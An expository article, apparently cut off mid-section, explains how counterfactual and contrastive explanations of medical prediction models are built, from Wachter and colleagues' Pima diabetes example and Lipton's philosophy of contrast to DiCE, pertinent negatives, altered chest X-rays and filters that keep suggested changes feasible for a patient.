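# Contrastive explanations of a patient's predicted diagnosis: how they are built and what they justify telling the patient

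## What a contrastive explanation of a diagnosis is

A contrastive explanation of a diagnosis is an account of why a patient falls into one clinical class rather than another, such as high rather than low risk of diabetes. When a computer assigns the class, it uses a classifier, a model that turns the patient's data into a score and then uses a threshold to assign one of two or more classes. The most common contrastive explanation in machine learning is a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the patient's data that would make the model give the other class.

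Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave an early medical example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They trained a small neural network to estimate the risk of diabetes, on a scale from 0 to 1, for women of Pima heritage. A program then searched for altered patient records that would bring the score to 0.5 and put each result into a sentence. The sentence for Person 1 was "If your 2-Hour serum insulin level was 154.3 ..." Person 2's was the same except for an insulin level of 169.5. Person 3's changed two values, plasma glucose to 158.3 and insulin to 160.5, and also gave a score of 0.51.

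Serum insulin here is the level of the hormone in the blood two hours into a glucose tolerance test, in which the patient drinks a measured dose of sugar. Person 1 learns that a level of 154.3 would yield a score of 0.51, but she does not learn her own level, so she cannot tell whether 154.3 is higher or lower than hers, or by how much. She does not learn her own score either, so she cannot tell whether 0.51 would be a higher or lower risk. The sentence also doesn't explain how a person would get her insulin to 154.3. In the same paper's loan example, which does better on the first two points, the applicant earned £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. The Pima sentences were, however, a demonstration that a program can find short, readable changes, and Wachter and colleagues compared them to the way doctors already talk about a body mass index over 40.

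### Scores, thresholds and diagnoses

The input to the Pima network is a row of eight numbers for each woman, called features: number of pregnancies, plasma glucose, diastolic blood pressure, triceps skinfold thickness, serum insulin, body mass index, a measure of family history of diabetes, and age. The output is a score, and somebody has to set a threshold to turn it into a class. The National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases' *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* covers 768 women aged 21 or over, 268 of them in the diabetic class and 500 in the other. In 1988, researchers ran an algorithm on these records that also produced a number between 0 and 1, and they set the threshold at 0.448, so a woman at 0.44 landed in one class and a woman at 0.45 in the other. They trained it on 576 of the records and tested it on the remaining 192, where its sensitivity and specificity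 were both 76%, meaning it correctly classified about three-quarters of the women in the diabetic class and about three-quarters of the rest. The others got the wrong class, and a reader can't tell from a counterfactual explanation whether the class it explains is right.

The choice of threshold has consequences. *Knowledge translation of prediction rules* distinguishes a prediction model, which gives a probability, from a prediction rule, which uses cut-points to sort patients into groups such as low and high risk. According to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a sensible cut-off balances the likelihood of benefit against the likelihood of harm. The three Pima sentences skip this step and give a score but no class. With a threshold of either 0.448 or 0.5, a score of 0.51 is high-risk. If Person 1 started at 0.8, the change to her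 insulin leaves her in the high-risk class, so the sentence does not answer "why high rather than low?" If she started at 0.2, the change does move her across the threshold, but the sentence then describes how a low-risk woman could have been classed as high-risk.

A score also differs from a diagnosis, and the word "predict" makes the difference easy to miss. Statisticians use it for a patient's present state as well as for future events, as *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* points out. The 2015 reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a disease is present at the moment of prediction, from prognostic models, which estimate the probability that some event will happen within a given period. The guideline's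 successor for machine learning, the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, keeps the distinction. The Pima data are prognostic, because the class records whether a woman received a diabetes diagnosis within five years of her measurements.

Clinicians diagnose diabetes by checking a patient's results against agreed criteria. *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* lists those of the American Diabetes Association, which include a fasting plasma glucose of 126 mg/dL or more and a level of 200 mg/dL or more two hours into a glucose tolerance test. Unless the patient's blood sugar is unmistakably high, the clinician needs two abnormal results. Age and skin-fold thickness are not among the criteria. Person 3's imagined glucose of 158.3 is well below 200, yet the network would give her 0.51 because it estimates how likely a woman with such numbers is to meet the criteria later.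 "You have diabetes", "you will probably develop it" and "the model gives you 0.51" are separate claims, and a counterfactual explanation accounts for the last.

### Why P rather than Q

The "rather than" in these questions comes from philosophy. When a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly answered that the money was there. The journalist wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, but his answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, credits the philosopher Alan Garfinkel with the point that the same event needs different explanations depending on the alternative it is compared with.

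Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, illustrated the idea with a medical case. Smith has paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, it explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. If Jones had syphilis too, it still caused Smith's paresis but does not explain the contrast. Lipton called what happened the fact and what it is contrasted with the foil. In classification, the foil is the comparison class, which the model did not predict. Under Lipton's difference condition, which Miller quotes in full, an explanation of why P rather than Q "must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q". That difference consists of a cause of P, such as Smith's syphilis, and the absence of a matching event where Q did not happen, as when Jones never had syphilis.

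The second part is there because of a rival account by David Lewis, who required only a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lipton objects that this requirement is too weak. Smith's syphilis would never have caused paresis in Jones, so it meets Lewis's requirement even when both men have syphilis, but then it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. Dennis Temple held that the contrast was superfluous, since "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that answering that question would take a full account of both P and not-Q, which is much more than the questioner wants.

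Lipton conceded that his condition works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. He thought the ideal comparison would be between Smith and Smith himself without paresis, but nobody can observe that, so Jones stands in for it. With a classifier, anyone who has access to the model can change one number in a patient's record and see whether the prediction changes. This makes the ideal experiment possible on the model, but it remains impossible on Smith himself.

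Tim Miller, a computer scientist, brought this literature into artificial intelligence. In his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he draws on more than 250 publications and concludes that everyday explanation is contrastive. People ask why when something surprises them, and the foil is what they expected, whether or not they mention it. Miller argues that a contrast makes explaining easier in practice. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, it is enough to cite the eight legs, since beetles have six, without mentioning the eyes or wings.

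According to the survey, Van Bouwel and Weber think that not every why-question has an implied foil, because some people simply want to know how a fact came about. They also sort contrastive questions by what varies, which is useful in a clinic. A patient may ask why she is at high risk rather than low, why she is at high risk while her sister is not, or why she is at high risk now when she was not two years ago. The usual counterfactual explanation answers only the first question. Answering the second would require the sister's record, and answering the third would require the patient's own earlier record.

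There is some evidence that people infer an unstated foil. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) had 200 Americans read 15 short scenes. One group judged which alternative a person asking a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind, and other groups judged the same alternatives in other ways. The best predictor of the chosen foil was what people thought could have happened instead, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for how close an alternative was to the actual event and 0.58 for what people had expected beforehand. Every answer offered was a contrast, so the experiment could not show whether people sometimes take a why-question to have no foil.

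The most direct test of the claim that people explain contrastively went against it. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) took 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations and had three annotators per biography mark the words that justified the label. In one setting, annotators explained why the text described the person as, for example, a surgeon, and in the other, why a surgeon rather than a physician. They marked four words on average in the contrastive setting and eight in the plain one. But the words marked in the two settings overlapped about as much as those marked by different annotators within one setting. Agreement across the settings ranged by occupation from 0.4 to 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eberle and colleagues concluded that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

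This weakens Miller's generalisation, but by less than the conclusion suggests. In one surgeon's biography, the annotators marked "medical degree" when the question was plain but not when the foil was a physician. The difference condition would predict this, since physicians have medical degrees too. A defender of Miller could add that people asked the plain question may have supplied their own foil, but that defence makes the claim very hard to test. Eberle and colleagues also caution that the marked words show how people justify a label they have been given, not how they would have reached it.

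Evidence that contrastive explanations help readers is mixed. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), 104 people read about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two of six scenarios, the full explanation in two, and had no clear preference in the other two. Quality ratings did not differ in any scenario. Trust in the system was somewhat higher after contrastive explanations, with a median of 3.5 against 3.0 out of five for the robot, but higher trust does not show that readers understood the explanations better. The study also did not test explanations of judgements about the reader's own health.

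This dispute matters less for a classifier with only two classes, because "why high risk?" and "why high risk rather than low?" are nearly the same question. On two sets of texts labelled as positive or negative in sentiment, Eberle and colleagues found that contrastive and plain explanations of a model's output agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) makes a related observation about contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, and counterfactual ones, which explore which minimal change to the input leads to another outcome. The two kinds differ when there are many classes, but the distinction blurs when there are only two.

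### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has a far more serious ambiguity. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue or unrealised, and shows that two fields use such statements for different purposes. Researchers in causal inference choose the "if" beforehand, such as a drug or a diet, and try to estimate the "then", which is what would have happened to people had they taken the drug or followed the diet. Researchers who explain predictions start with the "then", which is a different predicted class, and look for the "if", which is the input values that would lead the model to predict that class.

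The two also concern different things, the network and the patient's body. Anyone can check "Had the insulin entry been 154.3, the network would have returned 0.51" by running the network again. But checking "Had this woman's insulin been brought to 154.3, she would have been less likely to develop diabetes" directly would require observing the same woman both with and without the change. Since that is impossible, medical researchers compare groups in trials. A network trained on past records picks up whatever features go along with the disease, including early signs that do not cause it. Shmueli and colleagues warn that such correlations are not guaranteed to match real causes, and that recommendations drawn from them can lead people to make changes that have no effect.

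A counterfactual explanation can be faithful, meaning true of how the model behaves, and still be useless as medical advice. It describes a change in the model's prediction from one class to another. Describing a change in the patient's actual illness or risk requires a causal model, a statement of which variables affect which and by how much.

Wachter and colleagues presented their explanations as answers to the question of why a system holds a belief, whatever that belief rests on. In their example, someone considers a person trustworthy because the person is a Capricorn. The believer may well judge a Leo differently, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats variables as independent of one another, and defended this choice because accurate causal models are hard to build and even harder to explain to lay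 people. They added that explanations built on an accurate causal model might eventually help medical professionals decide which intervention would move a patient out of an at-risk group, but they did not intend their own explanations for that use.

### Understanding, contesting, altering

Wachter and colleagues set out three aims for these explanations, from the point of view of the person whose data the system processes. An explanation should help that person understand why the system reached a decision, give them grounds to contest an adverse one, and show what could change to get the desired result in future, given the current model.

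The Pima sentences give the patient only a limited understanding of the prediction. Person 1 learns that a different insulin value would bring the score to 0.51 if everything else stayed the same, but not which other changes might do so too. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several different counterfactuals, and they stress that each one captures only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

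Leaving out a patient's recorded value most harms her ability to contest the prediction. One important use of these explanations, in their account, is to guide people to errors in their own data, but Person 1 cannot check her insulin entry against a laboratory report unless someone shows her the entry. Insulin is the feature that most needs checking. R Documentation's *Pima.tr* describes the insulin data as "mainly missing" and leaves them out, while the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases lists no missing values at all. Both descriptions could be right if the missing values are recorded as zeros. For a woman whose record shows such a zero, a sentence about an insulin level of 154.3 would refer to a test that never took place, and she could spot the problem if her recorded value appeared beside it.

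Of the aims of contrastive explanation, changing the result transfers worst from lending to medicine. A loan applicant who gets the loan by raising her income to £45,000 has what she wanted, however the model reached its decision. A patient mostly wants to stay well, and the score matters to her as a sign of whether she will. But where a clinic uses the predicted class to decide who gets a referral or a drug, the class matters in itself, and a patient may reasonably want to know what would change it even if the change does nothing for her health.

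## Choosing the other class and finding the nearest case in it

If a classifier has only two classes, such as high risk and low risk, the comparison class is always the one it didn't predict. With three or more, someone has to choose it, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same prediction.

### Healthy, or the nearest rival disease

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, who most likely has flu rather than pneumonia. Both diseases cause cough and fever, so the absence of sputum and chills distinguishes them. If the same patient is compared with a healthy person, the cough and fever explain the diagnosis and the absence of sputum no longer matters. A patient who came in because she felt ill already knows that she isn't healthy, so a contrast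 with the rival disease will usually tell her more. Someone who feels well and comes for screening probably expected a clean result. If people contrast an event with what they expected, as Miller holds, her comparison class is "healthy".

*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) uses the example of a made-up disease with types 0, 1 and 2. The classifier is a Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to link the disease to the conditions it causes, and those conditions to three test results: blood pressure and heart rate (each low, normal or high) and a CT scan (positive or negative). It assigns the most probable type, which is type 2 for a patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan.

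Two minimal changes would each move her out of type 2: normal blood pressure, or a negative scan with a low heart rate. But she might ask "why not type 0?" That question has three minimal answers, each changing two results: a negative scan with a low heart rate, a negative scan with normal blood pressure, or a low heart rate with low or normal blood pressure. Normal blood pressure alone would only move her to type 1. A program that looks for any other class could therefore give her the blood-pressure answer, which is true of the classifier but doesn't explain why she isn't type 0.

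The method translates the classifier into logical formulas that cover every possible patient (only 18 in this example), so its answers are exact for that classifier. On larger networks, it solved 492 of 554 test problems within four hours each, while the best earlier program solved 166. The earlier program could handle only two classes, so all the test problems had two, and the comparison doesn't show how fast the method runs with many classes.

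Other programs pick the comparison class by default. The one that Dhurandhar and colleagues built uses whichever other class is easiest to reach. *Explanations based on the Missing* includes a test on company invoices that a network had sorted into low, medium and high risk. One medium-risk invoice was closer to high risk than to low, so its explanation was that a supplier on a list of forbidden parties would have made it high-risk. That is useful to an auditor, but a medium-risk patient in the same position would learn what would have put her at high risk, when she more likely wanted to know what separates her from the low-risk group.

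The remedy is to make the comparison class an input. For classifiers with more than two classes, *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) defines an explanation as a contrast between the predicted class and one specified alternative. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, lists a current tool called CFNOW that handles several classes and has options for comparing the predicted class with the alternative.

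Sometimes the patient has an alternative in mind that the classifier has no class for. Steroid tablets raise blood sugar, and a patient who takes them may want to know why the clinic thinks she is heading for diabetes rather than reacting to the tablets. If the only classes are "high risk" and "low risk", no change to her record can make the classifier predict a reaction to steroids, and the nearest low-risk case does not answer her question. Adding more labels does not solve this. *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2022) explains a chest X-ray classifier with 14 labels, but each comparison class is the absence of one finding, such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs). The explanation shows a radiologist what the classifier treats as fluid, but not what else might have caused the same shadow. The clinician has to work that out from the patient's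 history and further tests.

### Searching for the nearest case

Once someone has fixed the comparison class, a program can look for the nearest case in it. To train a classifier, a program holds the patients' records fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until its scores fit the labels. Wachter and colleagues turned this round. They held the weights fixed and adjusted one record, looking for the altered record x′ that minimises

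λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the patient's real record, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the score the model gives x′, y′ is the target score (0.5, say), and d is a distance between the two records. The first term grows as the score moves away from the target, and the second grows as the altered record moves away from the real one. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the program raises it step by step until the score is close enough to the target. Almost any optimiser that can train the model can also run this search.

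Choosing how to measure distance takes judgement. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, then adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the median of how far each person in the training data lies from the feature's median. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies widely between people. Wachter and colleagues preferred it to the standard deviation because a few extreme values hardly change it. They call this distance a sensible first choice, to be refined for each subject and task.

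### A worked patient

The following patient is invented, and so is the model. She is 60, with a body mass index (BMI) of 31 and a fasting glucose of 6.4 mmol/L. The model's score is

s = 0.03 × (age − 50) + 0.10 × (BMI − 27) + 1.5 × (glucose − 6.0)

For her, s = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.3, which the usual logistic formula turns into a probability of 0.79. The model classes a patient as high-risk if s is above 0, that is, if the probability is above 0.5. To reach the low-risk class she has to lose 1.3 points of score, and each feature could do this alone:

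| Feature | Her value | Change needed | Median absolute deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 43 years younger | 9 | 4.8 |
| BMI | 31 | 13 points lower | 4 | 3.25 |
| Fasting glucose | 6.4 mmol/L | 0.87 mmol/L lower | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Changing glucose gives the nearest case by a wide margin, so the explanation is "if your glucose were 5.5, the model would put you in the low-risk class". This is faithful to the model, which gives a score of −0.05 and a probability of 0.49 at that level. But it is easy to read too much into the explanation. A glucose of 5.5 is not a general cut-off, since a 50-year-old with a BMI of 27 would cross into the low-risk class at 6.0. The explanation also leaves out her age and BMI, which contribute more than half of her score.

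The search changes only glucose, rather than all three features a little, because glucose affects the score most per unit of distance. Changing it by one median absolute deviation changes the score by 0.75 points, compared with 0.40 for BMI and 0.27 for age. Taking 2 points off her BMI would add 0.5 to the distance and lower the score by 0.2. That would save only 0.27 of distance on glucose, so the total would rise from 1.73 to 1.97. Because the distance is a plain sum, it is smallest when the whole change goes into the most effective feature. The arithmetic is less tidy with a neural network, but the tendency is the same, which explains why the Pima sentences change only one or two values out of eight.

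Squaring the changes before adding them up removes this tendency. A small change in any feature then adds almost nothing to the total, so the nearest case differs a little in each feature. With the same median absolute deviations but squared changes, the nearest low-risk case to the invented patient is a woman of 56 with a BMI of 28.4 and a glucose of 5.78. The explanation for the same patient and model now has three parts, one of which is being four years younger.

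The weighting matters as much as the squaring. If the raw changes are added up without dividing by the median absolute deviations, changing glucose still gives the nearest case, with a change of 0.87 against 13 for BMI. But American laboratories report glucose in mg/dL, and 0.87 mmol/L is about 15.6 mg/dL. In those units the BMI change is smaller, and the explanation becomes "if your BMI were 18". Dividing by the median absolute deviation prevents this, because the deviation changes units along with the feature, but the result still depends on the reference group. If the developers had trained the model on people whose glucose varied less, with a deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.5, her glucose change would measure 3.5 and changing BMI would again give the nearest case. A clinic that uses such a tool should know which population supplied the deviations, since the explanation a patient reads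 would not show it.

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam mark of 48 and an above-average prediction, and they asked what would bring the prediction down to average. When the program measured distance by raw squared changes, it cut the grade average to an impossible −1.6 and the exam mark only to 45.9. Grades span a much narrower range than exam marks, so a change that was large for a grade average counted as small. With the weighted sum, the program left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam mark to 32.4.

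The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.9, so Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at each of the two values and kept the result nearer to the original case. A patient's sex or smoking status would need to be handled the same way.

### Getting several answers

A neural network's score can rise and fall in complicated ways as the record changes, so a search can get stuck at a record that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore started each search from several random records and kept the best result. They suggested that the runners-up could serve as alternative explanations. Extra searches add nothing for the invented patient, because her score is a plain sum and every successful search ends at the same glucose value.

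Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, found that random restarts do not reliably produce variety on neural networks either. Their program, DiCE, searches for a set of altered records together. It minimises a sum like that of Wachter and colleagues, averaged over the set, minus a bonus for diversity. The bonus is the determinant of a table with one row and one column per record, where each entry is 1/(1 + distance between the two records). The determinant is zero when two records are identical.

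For two records, the bonus is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between them, which DiCE measures as the average weighted change per feature. If the two suggestions for the invented patient are a glucose of 5.5 and a glucose of 5.4, they are 0.07 apart and the bonus is 0.12. If they are a glucose of 5.5 and a BMI of 18, they are 1.68 apart and the bonus is 0.86. With the weights that Mothilal and colleagues chose, the second pair scores much better overall, although the BMI record is almost twice as far from the patient as the glucose record.

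They compared the methods on 500 people from each of four datasets, covering income, consumer loans, credit risk and bail. Nearly all of DiCE's records were distinct and changed the prediction. On the bail data, when they asked for ten alternatives per person, most of the records from random restarts were duplicates or failed to change the class. DiCE's records were more varied, but as a result they lay further from the real person. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* describes DiCE as well suited to healthcare, but none of these four datasets is medical, and the published method assumes a classifier with two classes.

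Mothilal and colleagues also changed the term that moves the score towards its target. If the target is a probability of exactly 0 or 1, the search keeps enlarging the suggested changes long after the class has switched, for no benefit. In their version, the term falls to zero once the score has passed the threshold by a set margin. This margin makes a noticeable difference for the invented patient. The term reaches zero at s = −1, a probability of 0.27, so a search that minimised it fully would bring her glucose down to about 4.9 instead of 5.5. The lower figure leaves more room for measurement error but overstates the change needed to switch class. Finally, the program resets small changes to their original values one at a time for as long as the record stays in the new class, which shortens the list of changes.

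### What must be present and what must be absent

Dhurandhar and colleagues separately compute the two parts of explanations like the flu example at the start of this section, and they name the parts with existing medical terms. A pertinent positive is a finding whose presence is minimally sufficient to justify the classification, and a pertinent negative is a finding whose absence is necessary to it. In the flu example, the cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, and the sputum and chills are pertinent negatives. The researchers' program produces explanations of the form "this is class y because these features are present and those are absent". For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative is a missing short horizontal stroke at the top that would have turned it into a 5.

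The search resembles the earlier ones, except that the program may only add to the input when looking for pertinent negatives and only remove from it when looking for pertinent positives. The objective for pertinent negatives also has a term for realism. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress typical examples and rebuild them, rebuilds the altered input, and the program penalises the difference between the input and the copy. The difference is larger when the altered input is unlike the training data.

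Adding and taking away make more sense for symptoms than for laboratory values, because a symptom can be absent but a patient always has some glucose level. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest choosing the most typical value as "no signal" and treating any move away from it as adding something. Suppose the typical values are age 50, BMI 27 and glucose 6.0. The invented patient's glucose alone is then a sufficient positive, since it leaves a score of 0.6 when her age and BMI are set to typical. Her BMI alone and her age alone are also sufficient. She has no pertinent negative, because all three of her values are above typical and moving any of them further from typical only raises her score. A lower glucose, the change she would want to hear about, counts as taking something away, which the search for negatives rules out.

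For its medical test, *Explanations based on the Missing* used scans of resting brain activity from a public autism database, covering 147 autistic people and 146 others. The researchers reduced each scan to a table of how strongly activity in 200 brain regions fluctuates together. They trained a simple network to tell the two groups apart, then drew ten people at random, five from each predicted class. In four of the five whom the network classed as autistic, the pertinent positives were mostly connections in the visual network. In all five, the pertinent negatives mostly involved the default mode network, a set of regions active at rest. The pattern was reversed for the five classed as typical. Earlier studies had also reported too much connectivity in the visual network and too little in the default mode network in autism.

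That agreement is encouraging as a check on the method, but ten people is a very small sample, and the network was right only 61% of the time, when always guessing the larger group would score 50%. Dhurandhar and colleagues also switched off the realism term because they had too few scans to train an autoencoder. They suggest that such features could help reduce diagnostic errors, but the experiment did not test this. It supports a claim only about what this network relied on in these ten cases.

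### Altering an X-ray

The search is harder with images because an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, and the smallest change that moves the prediction is usually spread so thinly across them that no one can see it. Computer scientists call such changes adversarial perturbations and use them to attack classifiers. Wachter and colleagues point out that the calculation is essentially the same as their own. The altered image seems to fall just outside the range of real images, and they warned that the nearest case has to be a possible image as well as a near one.

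Singla and colleagues dealt with this by training a second model to draw the altered X-rays. The classifier they wanted to explain had learned from about 198,000 frontal chest X-rays. Their second model is a generative adversarial network, in which one part (the generator) draws images while another (the discriminator) tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Here the generator receives a compressed version of the patient's X-ray together with a requested probability, for instance 0.9 for an enlarged heart. Training pushes it towards images that pass three tests:

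- The discriminator cannot tell the image from a real chest X-ray.
- The classifier, when it receives the image, returns roughly the requested probability.
- A request for the patient's original probability gives back the original X-ray, with the anatomy and any pacemaker in place.

Raising the requested probability in steps produces a series of images in which the heart gradually grows, or fluid gathers at the base of the lung, until the classifier assigns a different class.

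For an enlarged heart, 91% of the new method's altered images moved the classifier's probability by more than 0.8, compared with 43% for CycleGAN, which translates X-rays between normal and abnormal without using the classifier. CycleGAN's images were more realistic by a standard measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images. When 12 radiology residents rated how much the images looked like chest X-rays, CycleGAN scored 4.55 out of 5 and the new method 4.24. Part of CycleGAN's advantage came from changing very little, and some residents saw almost no difference between its before and after images. A realism score alone therefore favours methods that barely change the image.

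The researchers also measured the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Doctors count a heart as enlarged when this ratio is above 0.5. The ratio rose when the classifier's prediction moved towards "enlarged" and fell when it moved the other way. This is better evidence than general realism because it links the change in prediction to a sign radiologists use.

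Preserving the patient's identity went less well. An automatic detector found the pacemaker in only 52% of the altered images of patients who had one, although the detector is only about 80% accurate and may have missed some. Some residents also noticed changes in image density unrelated to heart size. Singla and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to use density as a shortcut, but the generator might equally have introduced the change itself, and it is impossible to tell which from the altered images alone.

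Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to generative models because they explain one black box with another. Their method uses no generator. It starts from an image that the classifier classifies as healthy and finds the most similar image classified as diseased. It takes a minimal set of pixels from the diseased image that is enough for that classification. It then shifts the values in a small patch of the healthy image step by step towards the values of those pixels, and tries a larger patch if the class does not change. Every alteration can therefore be traced to a real image that the classifier had already classified as diseased.

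The method was tested on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. When the altered image had to stay close to the original, the method changed the prediction for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images, more than the two generative methods it was compared with. When this limit was relaxed, the generative methods changed more predictions on the skin images, mostly by altering the picture a great deal. One generative method's altered images also closely resembled each other, which suggests that it had learned a single alteration and applied it to every patient.

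*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite failure, in which an image crosses the classifier's learned boundary without looking like a member of the new class. This can happen because the learned boundary is only an estimate of the true one. The method uses flow matching, a technique that learns how to move smoothly between random noise and realistic images, to remove the information that marks an image's class and put in the information for the target class. It can then keep adding that information after the classifier's prediction has changed.

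Cao and colleagues added altered galaxy photographs, labelled with the target class, to a small training set. Images that stopped near the learned boundary lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while images pushed further into the target class raised it to 82.4%. So the second kind came closer to what the classes look like. But an image pushed well past the boundary is no longer the nearest case, and it shows less about where the original classifier's boundary lies. They tested digits, galaxies and faces, but no medical images.

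Whether an altered image needs to look real is therefore in dispute. Kelly and colleagues say that it doesn't when the purpose is to audit a classifier, because a small, medically meaningless patch that turns "healthy" into "tumour" reveals the kind of fault the auditor is looking for. But Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of methods for tissue slides, caution that blanking out part of a slide creates something that is not tissue, and that this distorts the explanation. Kelly and colleagues' method depends on a similar step, because it finds the important pixels by covering parts of the image, typically with zeros, and measuring how the classifier's output changes.

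Innani and colleagues also distinguish two properties that tend to be confused when an explanation is called "realistic". Causal validity means that changing a feature changes the model's prediction, and causability means that the explanation makes medical sense to a pathologist. An altered brain scan can be causally valid without making medical sense, and that may be enough for an auditor. But a clinician would mislead a patient by showing it to her as a picture of her own brain with a tumour.

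## Keeping the changes possible for this patient

For the invented patient, a woman of 60, any one of three changes would move the prediction to low risk: being 43 years younger, having a BMI of 18, or having a fasting glucose of 5.5 mmol/L. The search ranks these changes by distance, regardless of whether she could achieve them. Developers therefore add filters that limit what the search may change and by how much.

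Without filters, the altered records can include changes that a patient cannot make. In *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, Nahar, Siam and colleagues (2026) predicted heart disease from eleven features and generated altered records for two patients. For the low-risk patient, one of the records that changed the prediction to high risk described the same person about four years older. For the high-risk patient, all three records that changed the prediction to low risk altered the patient's sex. One of them also had a maximum heart rate 3.95 standard deviations below the mean, or about 39 beats a minute, although the lowest value in the data is 60. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can act on a change of sex, and suggest using such records to audit the model. A patient could do nothing with these records, but they would show an auditor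 that sex affects the prediction.

### Fixed features, one-way features and ranges

The simplest filter is a list of features that the search must leave alone, such as age, sex and family history. Another covers features that can change in only one direction, as age can rise but not fall. *CEnt* (El Zini, Mansour and Awad, 2023) builds both into its search. It approximates the classifier near one person with a decision tree, a series of questions about feature values, and then looks for the route through the tree to the other class with the lowest total penalty. Fixed features never enter the tree, and a change in a forbidden direction has an infinite penalty, so no route includes it. In the paper's comparison of ten methods, three, including the original method of Wachter and colleagues, could not protect fixed features, and only four could handle one-way features.

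Either filter removes age from the invented patient's explanation, although age contributes 0.3 of her 1.3 points. If she reads only about her BMI and glucose, she won't learn that her age raises her score. If she asks why she is at high risk, her age is part of the answer even though she can't change it, so a clinic that filters out fixed features has to mention them somewhere else.

A third filter keeps each feature within a range. The healthy range for BMI starts at 18.5, so a BMI of 18 is underweight. If the search may not go below 18.5, lowering her BMI removes at most 1.25 points, just short of the 1.3 she needs, so lowering BMI alone is no longer enough to change the prediction. This result depends on the chosen limit, since a floor of 18 would have allowed the change. A BMI of 19 also passes the filter, but this patient may not be able to reach it, because she would have to lose nearly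 two-fifths of her weight.

Keeping features within their ranges also doesn't stop an explanation from changing features that nobody can act on. In *GRACE*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) describe a program that changes at most five features, keeps each within its range in the data and avoids picking features that carry much the same information. They tried it on 699 records of breast-cell samples, in which each feature is a grade from 1 to 10. For one patient whom a neural network had classed as malignant, the program explained that the prediction would have been benign if "bare nuclei" had been 7 points lower and "clump thickness" 9 points lower. Bare nuclei are cell nuclei that have lost the rest of the cell around them. The new values are all legitimate grades, but neither the patient nor her doctor can lower them, because they describe what a tumour looks like under a microscope. A pathologist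 can still use the explanation to go back to the slide and check the two grades on which the prediction depends.

### Closeness to real patients, and few changes

Each value in an altered record can be possible while the combination is not, as when the diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two readings) exceeds the systolic. A further filter therefore favours records that resemble real patients. Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals*, worked with intensive-care records and set three criteria:

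- Plausibility: the altered record must be consistent with the patient population and contain nothing unlikely or impossible.
- Relevance: the changes should concern measurements that matter to the decision. For a ventilator, these would be oxygen saturation and breathing rate, not bilirubin, a pigment that doctors measure to check the liver.
- Sparsity: as few measurements as possible should change.

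In one study, classifiers used 48 hours of a patient's vital signs to predict whether the patient would need a ventilator or a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) in the next 24 hours. For one patient who was not expected to need a vasopressor, DiCE produced an altered record in which oxygen saturation fell from 98 to −98 and heart rate from 60 to −60. Limits at zero would have excluded the negative values, but the changes would still have been irrelevant, because doctors give vasopressors when blood pressure drops.

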